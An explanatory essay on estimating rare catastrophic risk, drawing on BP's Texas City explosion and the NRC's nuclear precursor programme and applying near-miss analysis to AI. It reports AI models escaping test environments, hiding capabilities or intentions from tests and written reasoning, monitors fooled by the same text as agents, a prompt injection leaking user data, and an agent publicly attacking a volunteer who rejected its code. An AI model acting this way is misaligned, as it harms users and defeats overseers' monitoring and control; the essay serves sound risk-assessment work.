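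Losses can also come in many sizes. In this invented example, each loss ten times as large is a tenth as common:

| Size of loss | How often it happens | Average cost a year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 times a year | $100 million | Almost certain |
| $10 million | 10 times a year | $100 million | Almost certain |
| $100 million | Once a year | $100 million | 99% |
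| $1 billion | Once in 10 years | $100 million | 39% |
| $10 billion | Once in 100 years | $100 million | 5% |

The true average loss is $500 million a year. But 58% of five-year periods include no losses of the two largest sizes, and records from those periods will typically show an average of about $300 million a year. If losses of $100 billion also happen once in 1,000 years, the true average is $600 million a year, but it would take centuries of records to find out whether they do.

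Nobody has enough data to draw up such a table for AI. Counting incidents avoids the problem only by ignoring how large each one is. The Taiwanese romance-scam ring and the missing-puppy scam, for example, each add one to the total.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

When disasters are too rare to count, people sometimes count small accidents instead and assume that the large ones rise and fall with them. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave this idea its best-known form in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He wrote that out of every 330 accidents, 300 caused no injury, 29 caused a minor injury and one caused a major injury. Safety trainers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since, often promising that reducing the accidents at the base will also reduce the major injuries at the top.

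Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers because, as the safety engineer Fred Manuele, one of his main critics, pointed out, the files behind them are lost. It is also hard to see how anyone could have reliably counted accidents that injured no one. And Heinrich counted as major any injury serious enough to report to an insurer, so the top level of his triangle represents harm far less severe than an explosion.

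Even a correct ratio wouldn't show that small and large accidents have the same causes. Suppose slips, falls and vehicles cause 96 of a refinery's 100 minor injuries a year, and leaks and bursts of pressure cause the other four. A campaign for handrails and better boots cuts the first group to 48. Meanwhile maintenance gets worse, and the second group rises to eight. The total falls by 44%, from 100 to 56, even though the danger of an explosion may have doubled.

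On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel, which BP did, led by former Secretary of State James Baker.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and other faults that can cause a fire or an explosion.

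BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. The panel found that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The company had collected some data relevant to process safety, but it apparently did not understand or accept what the data indicated about the risk of a major accident. The panel also thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses.

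The panel's report shows that the misreading was widespread. The panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, and noted that BP was not alone in judging process safety by injury rates. It also warned that time without an accident can make people complacent, and that "people can forget to be afraid". The report does not prove that better indicators would have prevented the explosion, because the panel's charter barred it from investigating the cause.

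Defenders of the triangle can reply that small and large accidents rise and fall together when they share causes. A corroded pipe may develop a pinhole leak or burst completely, so a refinery with more small leaks probably has a higher chance of a large one. The remedy is to count the small events that share causes with large ones. The Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting and to use new indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with its own triangle, which leaves out slips and falls. It has large releases of dangerous material at the top, smaller releases below them, and failures of safety equipment and procedures towards the base.

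A company that is good at preventing one kind of accident may not be good at preventing the other, even though careful management could help with both. The panel judged that the personal safety system at BP's refineries was relatively effective, but that the process safety system was not.

AI incident totals mix small and large harms, much as the injury rate did. Deepfake scams make up a large part of them, and halving the scams would lower the total without making a company any less likely to lose control of an agent. In both the break-in at Hugging Face and the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted by mistake, a model under test reached the real internet and did something there that nobody had asked for. A count of such events per million test runs would be closer to a count of leaks than the incident totals are.

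Some catastrophes may have no smaller versions to count. Someone who uses a model to help make a dangerous virus might fail several times in private and then succeed. For dangers like this, requiring reports of single unusual events, as the International Health Regulations do, is more useful than counting incidents.

### Evidence that doesn't require waiting

A model that can't carry out a necessary step of an attack can't complete the attack, and testers can use capability tests to find this out before anyone is harmed. The rule of three is much more useful here because testers can repeat a test hundreds of times. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 1%. That still may not be low enough, since at 1% an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

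Such tests are becoming less informative as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic also lists among its report's limitations that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, or hide what it can do. A model's failure on a test is therefore good evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers worked hard to get it to succeed.

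An inspector can directly examine the safeguards meant to prevent a disaster, such as monitoring, access controls and filters. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons. The record of harm had not revealed the gap. An inspector who regularly sent test requests through the classifiers might have found it within days.

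The rule of three also applies to planted violations. If inspectors plant 300 and the monitoring catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. The result is weaker evidence about violations that a capable model is trying to conceal, so inspectors should make some of theirs as hard to spot as they can.

Outsiders have begun to do this kind of work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned agents inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. METR made two judgments that a record of harms could not have supported or refuted. It agreed that the catastrophic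 risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

**Expert judgment.** Experts have to combine the test results and inspections into a view of the risk, and it is hard to tell which of them do this well. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. A hundred years without a catastrophe would favour the second expert by only about 2.5 to 1. Experts can't learn from their mistakes about events this rare the way weather forecasters do.

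Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. Companies report how well their models score on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, METR noted that it is also hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of experts or staff, meaning answers where things called 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, though the claim may still have been true.

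Experts are more useful when they give reasons that others can check. Testers can measure whether a model is able to work undetected for more than a few hours, so they can check a claim that the risk is low because it can't. "The risk is low" on its own is nearly impossible to test. A stated reason also shows when the judgment will be out of date. A regulator could require every rating to list the facts it depends on, and reopen the rating when one of them changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. METR's main reason for the July models was limited capability, so if the next model is markedly more capable, it should get a new review before the company puts it to work.

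## Using near misses to estimate the chance of disaster

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to estimate how close American reactors have come to disaster. A *precursor* is a near miss or fault that forms part of a known path to a disaster. The NRC takes a fault at a real plant and calculates how likely it was to lead to *core damage*, in which the fuel overheats and may melt.

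### From a fault to a probability

American nuclear plants must by law report certain faults and shutdowns. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains what happens next:

1. Reviewers check 100 to 200 reports a year against written criteria, such as the loss of a safety system, and discard about 85% of them.
2. An analyst places each remaining event on a computer model of that plant. The model sets out how an initial problem, such as a loss of outside electricity, could lead to core damage, and which equipment and crew actions could prevent it.
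3. The analyst marks whatever failed as failed and gives everything else its usual chance of failing. The model then produces a probability of core damage.

Even if a safeguard worked during a near miss, the analyst includes its usual chance of failure in the estimate. For example, if a pump started, but pumps of that kind fail to start once in 50 attempts, the analyst uses a one-in-50 chance of failure.

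An event is a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, an "important" precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The minimum for a precursor can be higher for events that shut down a reactor, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

Some faults have no visible effect, such as a backup generator that is broken for three months while outside power stays on. The analyst then calculates how much the fault added to the chance of core damage during those months. Suppose outside power fails once in 50 years, so the chance in three months is one in 200. The plant's other generator fails one time in 50, and the crew fails to cope without either generator one time in 20:

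**1/200 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/200,000**

That is five in a million, so the broken generator counts as a precursor.

In 2024 there were 165 reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Reviewers discarded 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth came from an inspection. The scores vary enormously from one event to another:

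| Event | What happened | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables, and the reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | False readings made operators think the steam generators held enough water, and they boiled dry | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Cracks and damage in the lid of the reactor vessel, along with other faults | 0.6% |
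| South Texas 1, 2024 | The plant lost outside power, and its backup generators and pumps started | 0.0004% |

From 2015 to 2024 the NRC found 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others, a difference that a simple count of precursors would not show.

### A worked example

Imagine that three safeguards stand between a fault and a disaster. In one event the first two fail and the third holds. Tests show that the third fails one time in 20, so the event carried a 5% chance of disaster. If four such events happen in a year, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is:

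**1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, or 19%**

A record of disasters alone would probably be empty after the first year. Even after five such years, with 20 near misses, there is a 36% chance that no disaster has happened. If none has, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.6 disasters a year. The near misses give an estimate of 0.2 disasters a year after the first year (4 near misses × a 0.05 chance of disaster for each).

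That estimate is also uncertain, because four events in one year are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about one to ten a year. Even if the one-in-20 figure is right, the expected number of disasters could therefore be between roughly 0.05 and 0.5 a year.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

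A gauge now suggested that the system was full, although it was losing water, and the operators turned off the emergency pumps too soon. They took about 25 minutes to realise that the valve was open and stop the leak by closing another valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was undamaged.

Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The accident began almost exactly as the Davis-Besse event had, according to the editor's note to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an article by Derivan, Davis-Besse's shift supervisor. But the Three Mile Island reactor was near full power. A control-room light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The operators misread the same kind of gauge, cut back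 the emergency water and left the leak open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

Davis-Besse's report to the NRC is dated 7 October 1977, less than two weeks after the event, so the failure to learn from the event was not due to a lack of reporting. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions about when to turn off the emergency water. The company did not pass this warning on to the plants or tell them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

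After the accident, one of the NRC's commissioners asked whether the warning in Dunn's memo could have prevented it. Denton (1980), in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, replied for the agency's reactor office that the NRC would have acted on the memo, that a year would have been enough time to do so, and that this might have prevented the accident or made it less serious. Denton called this answer highly subjective and conceded that the staff had paid little attention to operating procedures before the accident. The NRC would have given the warning high priority only if the manufacturer or a plant owner had endorsed it.

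The precursor programme began a few months after Three Mile Island, and its analysts later gave the 1977 event a score of about one in 1,000. At least 20 other events from before the accident have higher scores, so the 1977 event would not have stood out in a ranking by probability. No score captures the detail that mattered, which was that a trained crew had misread a gauge in a way that another crew was likely to repeat. Somebody has to read near-miss reports for details like that, as well as calculate a probability.

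### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying failure rates assumes that safeguards fail independently. In the worked example, suppose that in one case out of ten in which the first two safeguards fail, whatever broke them also disables the third. The chance of disaster in each event is then:

**(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 14.5%**

With four such events a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 47%, so the earlier figure of 19% was less than half the true one.

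The error can be larger when an analyst estimates the danger before anything has failed. If three safeguards each fail one time in 20, independently of one another, all three will fail together one time in 8,000. If a shared fault also disables all three one time in 1,000, they will fail together about one time in 890, which is nine times as often.

Nuclear plants have had many failures of this kind, and the NRC lists several among its significant precursors:

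- At Turkey Point 4 in 1973, none of the three backup water pumps started automatically, because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits.
- At Kewaunee in 1975, resin beads from a water-treatment unit clogged the strainers of all the backup pumps.
- At Salem 1 in 1983, both breakers that should have shut down the reactor automatically stuck because of the same kind of latch. An operator shut it down by hand about three seconds later. The breakers failed in the same way twice, three days apart.

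A fourth pump on the same circuit at Turkey Point would not have helped. Similarly, an AI company that uses one copy of a model to do a task and another to watch for misbehaviour may have less protection than it thinks, because text that tricks the first copy may also trick the second.

The company can measure this by testing the monitor on cases the first safeguard got wrong, rather than on a random sample. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of all planted violations but 30% of those that had already fooled the agent. The calculation should use 30%. With four such events a year, the chance of disaster that year would be 76%.

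### What AI would need

An AI precursor programme would need an agreed account of how a disaster could happen, logs of which safeguards held, and failure rates measured in tests. At present it would have some of the logs and failure rates, but very little of the agreed account.

AI researchers don't agree on how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, or whether today's models could, whereas nuclear engineers broadly agree on how a core melts. In one possible path, an agent escapes its test environment, gains control of important systems, avoids detection and resists being shut down. The Hugging Face breach would be near the start of that path. But one analyst might put the chance of the remaining steps at one in 100 and another at one in ten million, and nobody could show which was right.

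Narrower disasters are a better place to start. For example, an agent could destroy a hospital's patient records if it has permission to delete them, misunderstands an instruction, gets past the confirmation step and can reach the backups. Engineers can list these conditions, test each one and check real near misses against the list.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs and divides the causes of an incident into three groups. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with malicious instructions. *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

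An incident usually results from a combination of causes, each of which needs a different fix. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The hidden text is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter for such text is a system factor, and the agent's mistaking the text for its user's wishes is a cognitive error.

Ezell and colleagues want this information in order to find causes, but the same records would let an analyst estimate what else could have happened:

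| Information | Examples | Use in a precursor calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The user's requests, the agent's written reasoning, its actions | Finding which safeguards failed and which one stopped the event |
| System documentation and access | Training methods, standing instructions, access to the agent itself | Rerunning the event to see how often the agent makes the same mistake |
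| Information about tools | Permissions, error messages, security flaws | Working out how much more damage the agent could have done |

Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, because much of it is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies put some of it in their incident reports and keep the rest for investigators. They also cite evidence that training can lead a model to hide bad intentions from its written reasoning, so an investigator shouldn't rely on that reasoning to reveal its intentions.

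AI investigators have one advantage over nuclear investigators, who cannot replay a reactor accident. A company that has kept the right records can put the same agent in a copy of the same situation 200 times. If the agent makes the dangerous mistake in 30 of those runs, the estimated chance of the mistake at that step is 15%.

If a monitor misses 15 of 300 planted violations, its estimated failure rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 8%. In the example of four near misses a year, that range alone means the 19% chance of disaster could be anywhere from 11% to 28%.

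Unlike a faulty valve or pump, an AI agent that meets an obstacle may try again in another way, and so may a criminal using it. The failure rate for a single attempt therefore understates the danger, so logs should record every attempt, including those that the safeguards stopped.

### Early signs in public posts

Companies hold most of the logs, so some researchers have looked for early signs in what users post online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer or user did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

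They collected posts on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include a word suggesting deception or alarm, and contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They then narrowed down the results:

- The search found about 3.4 million posts.
- A cheap language model kept 183,420 that might describe a real case.
- A stronger model scored those from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5.
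- Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The monthly number rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of AI deception can't easily explain the whole increase. But several companies released new agents during those months, and more people were letting agents work on their files. If agent use tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post convincing evidence, the count would rise almost fivefold with no change in how agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no denominator and can't separate these explanations.

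Most of the incidents were minor or only partly documented. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. None scored 9, and none was catastrophic. In the one incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to a volunteer software project and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

A screenshot may be fake or leave out the user's request. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions rather than pursued a goal of its own. Many X users are programmers, and employees who see something alarming at work often can't post it. The count therefore misses many cases and probably includes some that don't belong.

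Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their work to near-miss reporting in aviation. The comparison is fair for the first step of a precursor analysis, which is finding events worth examining. But their scores mainly measure how good the evidence is, not how close the event came to disaster, and a post seldom shows which safeguards were left. A regulator could ask the companies for the logs of the 30 incidents that scored 7 or 8, which is about as many events as the NRC's analysts examined in 2024.

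### Cheap lessons or another biased count

Supporters of near-miss analysis argue that near misses are plentiful and that people can learn from them without suffering a disaster. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the NRC's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The accident at Three Mile Island was the only one of its scale at an American commercial power reactor in those years, so accidents alone would have provided very little to learn from.

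Precursors can also show which safeguard needs attention. Emergency generators failed in 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, tying the record for any three-year period, even though the total number of precursors was near its lowest. The NRC can see from this that plants should look at their generators, even without an exact probability of core damage.

Doubters reply that this works for reactors because of conditions that AI doesn't meet. Sattison points out that the NRC stations inspectors permanently at every plant and heavily penalizes failure to report, so compliance is "virtually absolute". AI companies report few near misses, and the number depends on how hard each company looks. More reporting, as the federal guidance and GovAI recommend, would supply more events but not a causal model of how they could lead to disaster, and without that model a total of near misses is still a biased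 count.

Even with its models, the NRC has had trouble estimating the chance of disaster from near misses. In 1990 its analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because these were impractical to analyse or lacked information. The first study, which used events from 1969 to 1979, estimated about one severe accident every 430 reactor-years, or one about every four years across 100 reactors. The United States has had none since Three Mile Island. Plants made many improvements after that accident, so the estimate may have been right at the time, but it may also have been much too high.

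The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was about 14 times lower. Sattison attributes some of the fall to better equipment and extra protection, but warns against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and the models kept changing. Definitional drift was therefore a problem here too, even though the programme had far better data than any AI database.

The doubters' other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model contains only the paths that somebody has thought of, and an unprecedented failure may have no recorded precursor. The candle fire at Browns Ferry has the highest score of the precursors described here, yet in 2024 most of the NRC's plant models still left out fires inside the plant, and analysts had to assess that risk separately. Earthquakes were not in all the models until 2017. A new AI model could have an ability that no earlier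 one had, and its first serious failure could come without any near misses.

The doubters seem right about near-miss totals and about any single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe. But their objections are weaker when a company compares two safeguards or decides which one to repair first. If a monitor failed in 12 near misses and an access control failed in two, the monitor probably deserves attention first, unless it had to act far more often or its failures did less damage.

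Unprecedented failures need a different kind of record. Sattison argues that if analysts can't place a noteworthy event on their models, the models may be inadequate. An AI authority could therefore publish how many near misses fitted none of its known paths to disaster. If 40 out of 60 fitted none, it should describe those 40 in detail and put little trust in a probability based on the other 20.
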